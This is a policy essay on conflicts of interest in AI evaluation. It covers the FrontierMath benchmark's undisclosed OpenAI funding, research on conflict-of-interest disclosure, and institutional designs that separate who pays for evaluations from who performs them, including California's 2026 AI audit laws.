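Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, disclosed far less about its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, when it launched. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 difficult problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly.

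Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. The first four versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch had asked the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. A contractor later wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most of the mathematicians seemed to believe the questions and answers would stay entirely private.

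On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. In a fifth version of its paper, dated the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not explain that OpenAI had most of the answers.

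The rest became public in January 2025 because of the contractor's post. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. But Epoch later said that the agreement never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that many of them weren't told.

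Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch had held back a set of problems from OpenAI as a further safeguard. But Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing this set. So when OpenAI announced its score, nobody outside the company could check it against problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

*OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. This doesn't show that the earlier score of 25 per cent was false, because OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

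### Secrecy and access did different harm

Secrecy mainly harmed the contributors. Some wanted to help the world notice dangerous progress in AI without speeding it up, so they might have refused to write problems for OpenAI. It also misled readers in December, who took the 25 per cent as a score on a private test. Two sentences of disclosure in the first version of the paper would have prevented both harms.

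Disclosure would not have reduced OpenAI's advantage from having the FrontierMath problems. A company that holds a test can train on it, but it can also benefit without doing so, by running the test on dozens of experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI's rivals could not have used FrontierMath to guide their development, and OpenAI staff denied having done so for o3.

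Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about which harm was worse. One didn't mind the money or the access and objected only to the concealment. Another came to think that the access was "kind of a big deal" and that the late disclosure of the funding was fairly minor.

Epoch AI now holds some answers back, so its results can be used to test whether access raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

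| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290 problems) | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

If access had helped a lot, the model should have done better in the first column both times. It did so only on the easier problems, and neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch had held back.

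The evidence is reassuring but weak. The ten-point gap in the first row has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so an advantage of 20 points is still possible. Epoch also found errors in 42 per cent of the problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, after these tests. A better check would be whether models from Google and Anthropic show the same gaps. If they do, one group of problems is probably just easier than the other.

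Comparing a model's scores on problems OpenAI had seen with its scores on problems OpenAI had not seen would miss a subtler benefit of access. If OpenAI used the problems to choose better training methods, its models would improve on both sets.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to announce both publicly. It has largely done so. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current web page, carries a notice that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also adopted a different ownership arrangement for its next benchmark, a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and sells the answer-checking programs to anyone. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

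Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, in January 2025. It also names companies that have hired Epoch, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't list what they paid and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. It therefore shows that Coefficient gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, but not what OpenAI paid to create it. One LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that cost at between $400,000 and $2 million.

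Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and chip companies, reasoning that it would then have more to spend if AI boomed, when its work would matter most. It doesn't name the companies on the page. Epoch now discloses more than most organisations in the field, but readers still can't work out how much it depends on any one developer.

### Ties that a list of authors doesn't show

In language research, readers often have only the authors' affiliations to help them spot a conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg used the affiliations listed on papers from 2000 to 2024 and found an author from industry on 28 per cent of them. Their count misses professors who list a university but also consult for a company, hold its shares or receive its grants. How often language researchers declare such ties remains unknown, and ACL conferences don't require them to. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a short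 statement or a checkbox when authors submit a paper. The same researchers already declare such ties when they publish in journals.

The affiliations listed on a paper can leave out its authors' ties to companies. In a 2024 policy article, seventeen authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together.ai.

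In October 2024 the article gained a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. This note is close to useless because it gives readers a reason for suspicion without identifying whom to suspect. A reader who knows that one author helps run AI research at Meta can examine more closely the passages that would suit Meta.

The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues reported no such tie for twelve of the authors. Some of the omitted jobs were well known within the field, but the article was written for policymakers, who were much less likely to know about them.

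### Experiments on advisers who disclose

People may not make good use of a disclosure even when it is complete. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment. One person guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for a more accurate guess. A second person, who had a better view of the jar, gave advice. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and only some guessers learned about this.

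Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice less than they should have, and advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew. The advisers seem to have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned, and they had a reason to inflate their advice to offset the discount they expected.

Disclosure could leave readers worse off. Suppose a company's researchers rate the risk from its model on a scale of 0 to 100, and the true risk is 50.

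| | Researchers understate the risk by | Readers add back | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hide the conflict | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| They disclose it and their bias stays the same | 10 | 6 | 46 |
| They disclose it and their bias grows | 18 | 6 | 38 |
| They disclose it and were accurate all along | 0 | 6 | 56 |

Disclosure helps in the second row but does harm in the third, where the researchers' bias grows by 8 points and readers correct for only 6. In the last row, honest researchers lose some of the trust they deserve. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) calls this the "disclosure penalty" and reports six experiments on it with 1,766 participants.

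Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is meant to protect. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow the advice, because they now knew that refusing would cost the adviser money. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same team, reports four more experiments, three with imagined medical visits and one with real money at stake. People worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation.

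Later work shows that the effects of disclosure depend on the setting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias if advisers think their profession puts clients first, and increase it if they think everyone looks after themselves. *Biased Advice* (Robertson) found that disclosure is more useful when the adviser knows only a little more than the listener. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure can make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, though less so when they stop to think about what they have read.

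Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the more encouraging results because, they argue, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where the main worry is honest people whose methods happen to suit a funder.

Not all of this applies to written research. Someone reading a paper is unlikely to worry about offending its authors, though an official who meets the same company every month might. Readers are more likely to discount the findings too little, especially if they can't check the work. A specialist who learns that Iterate wrote the test can look for tasks that favour Iterate's methods, but a minister or journalist can do little more than guess how much less to trust the paper. A disclosure is therefore more useful if it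 explains which results the conflict could have affected, and how.

Disclosure laws have changed the behaviour of the people who make and receive payments, but not always as intended. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of American laws on drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. A similar law for AI might discourage small grants and free credits while leaving the largest and most worrying relationships unchanged.

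### The philosophers' letter

In the summer of 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, two philosophers of science at the University of California, circulated an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. O'Connor said that philosophy and industry had grown much closer in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). The letter soon had about 170 signatures.

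O'Connor and Callender fear that philosophy is vulnerable to the tobacco industry's tactic of funding lines of research that suit the funder. Technology companies now pay for labs, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics, but philosophers have almost no custom of declaring such ties.

Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry, answered the letter in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He accepts its central request because, although Anthropic's funding doesn't make an argument less sound, a philosopher with a grant might still give weak objections plenty of space and rush past strong ones. He thinks the letter goes too far in asking about close personal relationships with companies' employees and in applying the new rule to old papers.

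He mainly objects that the letter addresses the smaller bias. He argues that most work in AI ethics is already hostile to AI because journals prefer criticism, grants go to people who find problems, and chatbots have made professors' jobs harder. In his view, a few philosophers with industry money would make the field slightly less lopsided.

Callender replied that a minority can do great damage. Most funding for the research that linked smoking to cancer came from public and nonprofit sources, but a small amount of industry-funded work helped delay action because companies could quote it to legislators and the press. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than industry funding does, and in the opposite direction.

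Kumar doesn't count the papers on each side, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain, but career incentives are certainly secondary interests. Disclosure is a poor remedy for an incentive that everyone in a field shares. If every author gains from criticising AI, readers would learn nothing about a particular paper from a declaration that appeared on all of them. Industry money is worth declaring because only some authors have it. Kumar's point is a good reason to fund a wider range of research, but it doesn't justify disclosing less.

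He also fears what might come next, since the letter suggests that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". Daniel Greco, a philosopher who works under contract for an AI company, asked whether that meant refusing to review papers with industry funding. Callender said the two were asking only for transparency, and that there are options between a declaration and a ban. The University of California, for example, accepts tobacco money but puts it through a special review.

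Lin signed the letter but worried that disclosure would be a burden. He asked whether he would have to declare every conference that paid his travel costs, and said he could never work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. O'Connor replied that inconvenience was no reason to leave industry influence undisclosed, and Callender recalled the Bahamas trips that drug companies once gave doctors. Lin still thought journals should begin with whatever the law or the customs of the field already require.

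Another commenter, J.P. Loo, made the most practical suggestion, a public register of interests. Each researcher would keep one list and link to it from every paper, so they would need to declare a trip only once. Readers could also see how a researcher's ties had changed since a paper came out. A register would suit AI safety particularly well because authors can link to it from a forum post or preprint as easily as from a journal article.

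## Ways to separate the payer from the evaluator

Disclosing who paid for a study still leaves the payer in control of it. A company that hires an evaluator usually decides who does the work, what they test, how much they earn and what they may publish. It can choose a lenient evaluator, keep the test away from a weakness, reward a favorable result with more work, or keep an unfavorable one private.

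A reform that takes only one of these decisions away from the developer may achieve little. OpenAI paid no fee for the review of the Hugging Face break-in, but it chose the reviewers, had a say in the questions and decided which non-public facts they could print. A developer that paid the full cost would have had less influence than OpenAI did if someone else had made all four decisions.

### The Gujarat experiment

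The best evidence that separation works comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory picks and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

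In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different audit system. Under the old one, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

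The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
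4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent of the re-checks found levels above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

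The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of a drop in water pollution. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where an honest report was most likely to lead to severe penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings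 nearly halves it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the experiment had no group that got every change except the bonuses. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and call these numbers "far from definitive". They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment shows what happens when plants no longer pay their auditors, but not whether companies would accept a compulsory fee.

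### What would carry over to AI

Flat fees and a central pool would be easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat's first year, while only a handful of groups can test for some AI dangers. With three eligible evaluators, a developer could still try to stay on good terms with all of them, but it could no longer drop the one it liked least, which would remove much of the pressure that industrial selection puts on evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of an AI developer probably would.

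Re-checks would catch invented or careless results if a second group ran the same tests on the same version of a model. They would help less if the test was badly chosen. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same chemicals by the same procedure, but AI evaluators disagree about which procedure to use. Two groups could therefore agree on a reassuring score from a test that misses the danger.

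Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In AI, someone could train a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw and give evaluators both that copy and a normal one. A fund could pay bonuses for accuracy without anyone agreeing on how dangerous the real model is. Including normal copies would prevent evaluators from earning the bonus by reporting a flaw every time.

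The shortage of evaluators also makes punishment less credible. Suppose an evaluator gains g by softening a report and loses L if a re-check exposes it, which happens with probability p. Honesty pays only if

p × L > g

If the chance of exposure is one in five, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter misconduct. When a developer's goodwill is worth $200,000 to the evaluator, the penalty has to exceed $1 million. Exclusion from the pool could easily cost an evaluator that much, but a regulator with only three qualified evaluators would hesitate to exclude one.

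A voluntary pool is vulnerable when it has few contributors. If four developers contribute equally, any one of them can threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. In Gujarat, a regulator had the power to act on what auditors reported. Without such a regulator, more honest evaluations would inform the public but might not change what developers do.

### Keeping auditors out of other business

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, removes much less of the payer's power. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position could lose both incomes by objecting to the accounts.

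The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors of listed companies from selling those companies most other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and financial system design. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish bad work. But the company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm for decades. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US markets regulator had argued for compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

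The results are modest. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The 46 per cent figure also doesn't show what would have happened without the Act.

A similar rule for AI would bar a company from testing a model for a developer that also buys its security software or consulting. This would reduce conflicts of interest at firms such as Gray Swan, but some of the most experienced evaluators might choose to sell rather than test.

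### The settlement with Wall Street's research departments

The closest precedent for research inside AI companies is a 2003 settlement with investment banks. These banks earned fees by helping companies sell shares, and also employed analysts who told investors which shares to buy. During the dot-com boom, analysts had a reason to praise the banks' clients, because negative findings could lose their employer business. A safety team's findings can do the same to an AI developer.

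Ten banks settled in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, sets out the main terms:

- Research and investment banking had to occupy physically separate departments.
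- Senior managers set the research budget without advice from the bankers, and without regard to what the bankers earned.
- Bankers had no say in analysts' pay, performance reviews or choice of companies to cover.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business.
- For five years, each bank had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. The banks paid $432.5 million for this, but an independent consultant at each bank had the final say on which research to buy.

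*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque and two colleagues that compared analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2009 with the median rating from all the analysts who covered the same company. Before the settlement, analysts rated their own banks' clients too generously. Afterwards this bias fell by as much as 81 per cent at the 12 banks that had settled, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. Most of the bias that remained at first came from analysts hired before the settlement, and their replacements showed none.

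Large banks outside the settlement had to follow new industry rules from the same period, but their analysts stayed biased. Larocque thinks the settlement worked because it made biased research more expensive for the banks that had been caught. But the investigation, fines and separation came together, so the study can't show that separate departments would have worked without the punishment. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared American analysts with foreign ones around company mergers. American analysts became less optimistic about their banks' clients over a 180-day period, but the results for the 90 days before a merger announcement were mixed.

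The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end them (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court later approved the change. The SEC relied partly on Rule 2241, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, introduced in 2015. Cook explains in *Time to Move On* that this rule still bars bankers from supervising analysts, reading their drafts or influencing their pay, and that it covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to dropping the requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers talked.

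Cook runs FINRA and was defending its own rule, but fairly points out that analysts at several of the settling banks broke the rules on soliciting business in 2014, when the settlement was still in force. Larocque's data stop six years before Rule 2241, so they can't show whether the rule will keep the bias down. FINRA may also loosen the rule, since it is working on how to "streamline" its research rules.

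AI developers could copy some of these terms. Managers who don't run the product could set the safety team's budget, and product staff could lose their say in the team's pay and promotions. Complete separation would be a mistake, though, because safety researchers often need to work with engineers to fix what they find. Separating only the people who judge whether a model is safe to release would make more sense. They would still work for the company that sells the model, but anyone could use Larocque's method to check on them by comparing the company's ratings of its own models with the median rating from other evaluators.

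### The Health Effects Institute

The US motor industry and the Environmental Protection Agency founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 because neither trusted the other's research on exhaust fumes. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* reports that the two sides typically provide balanced funding, and lists oil companies and Coefficient Giving (under its old name) among the institute's other supporters.

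The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute, which then appoints two expert committees without asking the sponsors. The research committee chooses and oversees studies, and a separate review committee critiques the results, so nobody reviews a study they picked. The institute says it publishes every result, positive or negative, with the reviewers' commentary. Sponsors have some influence over the subjects because they contribute to a five-year research plan, but the institute says they take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the studies.

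In its best-known test, the institute re-examined two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. DieselNet reports that the EPA, Congress and industry had asked for the work because regulation depended on it. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues checked a sample of the original data and then tried other methods of analysis. Their audit reproduced almost all of the Harvard study's numbers, including a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

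The institute published this result even though it was bad news for the industry that had paid for about half of the institute's work. One case can't show that sponsors never influence the research, but it shows the advantage of an arrangement that both sides accept before they know the answer. AI developers and their critics could use a similar arrangement to settle a dispute about a dangerous model, provided the developer gave the researchers access to it.

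### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, gambling companies in Britain had to give money for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they chose how much to give and which organization on an approved list to give it to. Some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that depended on donations from the industry whose harms it dealt with.

In April 2025 the government replaced these donations with a compulsory levy of 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of what a company keeps after paying out winnings. Online companies generally pay the highest rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the levy, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half the money goes to treatment led by the National Health Service, 30 per cent goes to prevention, and 20 per cent goes to research through the public funding body UK Research and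 Innovation. GambleAware announced that it would close by March 2026.

Under the levy, a gambling company can no longer punish a researcher by giving less or reward a friendly charity by giving more. It is too early to know whether research findings will change. A weaker tie also remains, because the research budget still rises and falls with the industry's income. The main lesson for AI is that a government can turn an industry's donations into a predictable public fund without making taxpayers cover the cost.

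### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas into a model for funding independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. All four authors have an interest in the proposal, because they belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and a compulsory fund would create more work for evaluators.

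One proposed model draws on the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under the proposed model, the money would move in five steps.

1. **Collection.** A law makes AI companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, including how many families of models a company has, how much they change and how complex the tests are. Smaller companies pay less.
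2. **Custody.** A fund administrator holds the money. It sits within the body that designates IVOs but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. A public authority approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. **Allocation.** The administrator divides the money into five accounts. They pay for ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve, better methods and new evaluators, public reports, and administration. The reserve covers repeat tests and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto its use.
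4. **Selection.** Qualified IVOs submit plans for each evaluation. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules first rejects those that lack the skill or security, then compares the costs of the rest. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them. A company may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a different one.
5. **Payment.** The IVO is paid in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over the evidence and submitting its final assessment. It must have used qualified staff and followed its approved plan, or justified any changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

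The independent verification organization (IVO) sends its findings to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The company can't suppress or alter the findings. The oversight body also reviews some evaluations, chosen at random or because they are high-stakes or disputed, and can withdraw an IVO's designation for bad work.

Like the Gujarat experiment, the model has a central pool and repeat tests, but a committee assigns the evaluators instead of random selection, and there is no accuracy bonus. A committee can match evaluators to difficult jobs, which matters in a field with so many specialities, but it can also develop favourites. A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to decide who is qualified for a job and then draw lots among them.

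The table shows how much control the paying company keeps over each decision under these designs. "Partly" means that the company has some influence or that only some of its staff are excluded.

| Design | Who is hired | What is studied | How much is paid | What is reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2003 bank settlement | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
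| Gujarat experiment | No | No | No | No |
| Health Effects Institute | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gambling levy (research) | No | No | No | No |
| Kalkar and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

The three designs that remove all four decisions need a government's authority. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their model don't exist yet, so its row describes a plan, whereas people have tried the Gujarat design.

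### Two existing AI funds

AI companies already contribute voluntarily to shared funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, provided more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum took over running the fund.

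Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to reward a particular researcher. But the companies share an interest in some findings, such as that their products need no new regulation. An administrator from outside the industry originally managed the grants, which was the most useful safeguard in the design, but an industry body now manages them.

The Alignment Project, which received OpenAI's $7.5 million, has a better arrangement because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, makes the grants. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute, along with public bodies and philanthropy. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total, large enough that the institute would notice if OpenAI didn't give again. The institute has another reason to keep developers happy, because it depends on them for access to the models it tests.

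Both funds mainly support research rather than decisions about whether a contributor may release a particular model, so the conflict is milder than in a paid evaluation. Either fund could reduce it further by asking companies to commit several years' money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. But the trust still needs occasional additions from Meta, so an irrevocable gift delays dependence on the donor without ending it.

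### Cost, expertise, capture and delay

The largest developers could afford a compulsory fund. A levy of 0.1 per cent, the lowest rate in the gambling scheme, would raise $50 million a year from companies with a combined revenue of $50 billion. The banks paid an average of $86.5 million a year for independent research over five years. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should pay because they profit from the risk and know most about it. Their sliding scale would protect start-ups.

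A less visible drawback of separation is that it may make the work less attractive. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* cites evidence that an unusually large number of top-rated analysts left the profession after the 2003 settlement changed how banks could pay them. A statement published by Markets Media attributes a decline in research on smaller companies to the settlement. Cook also describes a decline but gives several causes. If a public fund paid AI evaluators much less than developers do, the best could leave to work for the developers, so the fund would have to pay close to market rates.

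Rules can also let conflicted experts help but not make decisions. The Health Effects Institute sometimes asks people with ties to its sponsors to review special reports if they have unique expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what an evaluation should involve, but not vote on who gets the work. Access for evaluators is a bigger problem, because money alone can't secure it. A compulsory fund would also need a legal right of access.

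Companies that pay into a fund can gain influence over it, for example by lobbying for a friendly administrator or a smaller budget, or by offering committee members jobs. Fixed terms, published decisions and a ban on industry votes make this harder. Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that the fund should also disregard developer-funded work when it compares evaluators' records.

Governments have secondary interests too. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute $15 million in September 2025 for five years of work, and HigherGov, which reproduces federal grant records, lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the grant's goals. Nothing suggests that this goal has changed the institute's research, but a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might prefer a fund that causes them little trouble. Money from several governments, or from both government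 and philanthropy, would make the fund less dependent on any one funder.

Independent committees can also be slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Health Effects Institute had completed only 4 of its 49 projects in its first six years. An AI developer could release many models in that time. But the institute was doing original research. Testing a model by an agreed method is more like measuring a factory's waste water, and half of Gujarat's re-checks took place within ten days of the audit. A fund that collects fees in advance and keeps a list of approved evaluators could start testing as soon as a model was ready, and leave the slower research on methods for between releases.

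## What AI laws and standards require of evaluators

Under the AI laws that US states passed in 2026, the developer chooses its evaluator and usually pays it directly, so the laws try to protect the evaluator's judgement by restricting its other ties to the developer. None of these laws pools developers' fees or assigns evaluators at random.

A hypothetical evaluator, Alder, illustrates which conflicts of interest these rules cover. Alder earns $10 million a year. Birch, a large private developer, pays Alder a flat $1 million for a safety audit and $3 million for a tool that monitors Birch's AI agents. The audit fee is only 10 per cent of Alder's income, but the two payments together make up 40 per cent. Cedar, a venture fund, owns 20 per cent of Alder and 6 per cent of Birch.

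If Birch is worth $50 billion and Alder $50 million, Cedar's stake in Birch is worth $3 billion and its stake in Alder $10 million. Cedar would lose $30 million if Alder published an audit that lowered Birch's value by 1 per cent, but only $10 million if Alder went bankrupt.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, but may not accept contingent payment. The agency must also consider whether the IVO prevents financial relationships from affecting its judgement and is free of "operational or management dependence" on the developer and its affiliates.

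That phrase leaves out financial dependence. Alder could earn 40 per cent of its income from Birch and still qualify, if it convinced the agency that the money didn't affect its judgement. An embedded evaluator might find the test harder to pass even if it took no fee, because its dependence is operational. SB 813 has no specific rule about who owns an IVO or what else it sells, though the agency could add one.

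Developers don't have to hire an IVO, so a developer that expects an unwelcome verdict can go without one. An early draft of the bill gave them a stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that under this draft, a court hearing an injury lawsuit would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This makes a favourable verdict less valuable, so developers have less temptation to buy one but also less reason to seek one.

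AB 1405 has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. From January 2029, anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a relationship.

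Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, including any control that they materially designed, installed or operated for the client. This would stop Alder from auditing Birch's monitoring if Alder had set up the tool. The rule might not apply if Birch bought a standard product and installed it without help, because Alder arguably didn't design it for Birch. If Alder audited something the tool doesn't affect, such as Birch's safeguards against biological weapons, only the general test of independence would apply.

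The general test is broad enough to cover Cedar, but someone would first have to notice Cedar. When auditors register, they must give the state their certifications, a description of their services, and their procedures, but they don't have to name their owners or list their other contracts with clients.

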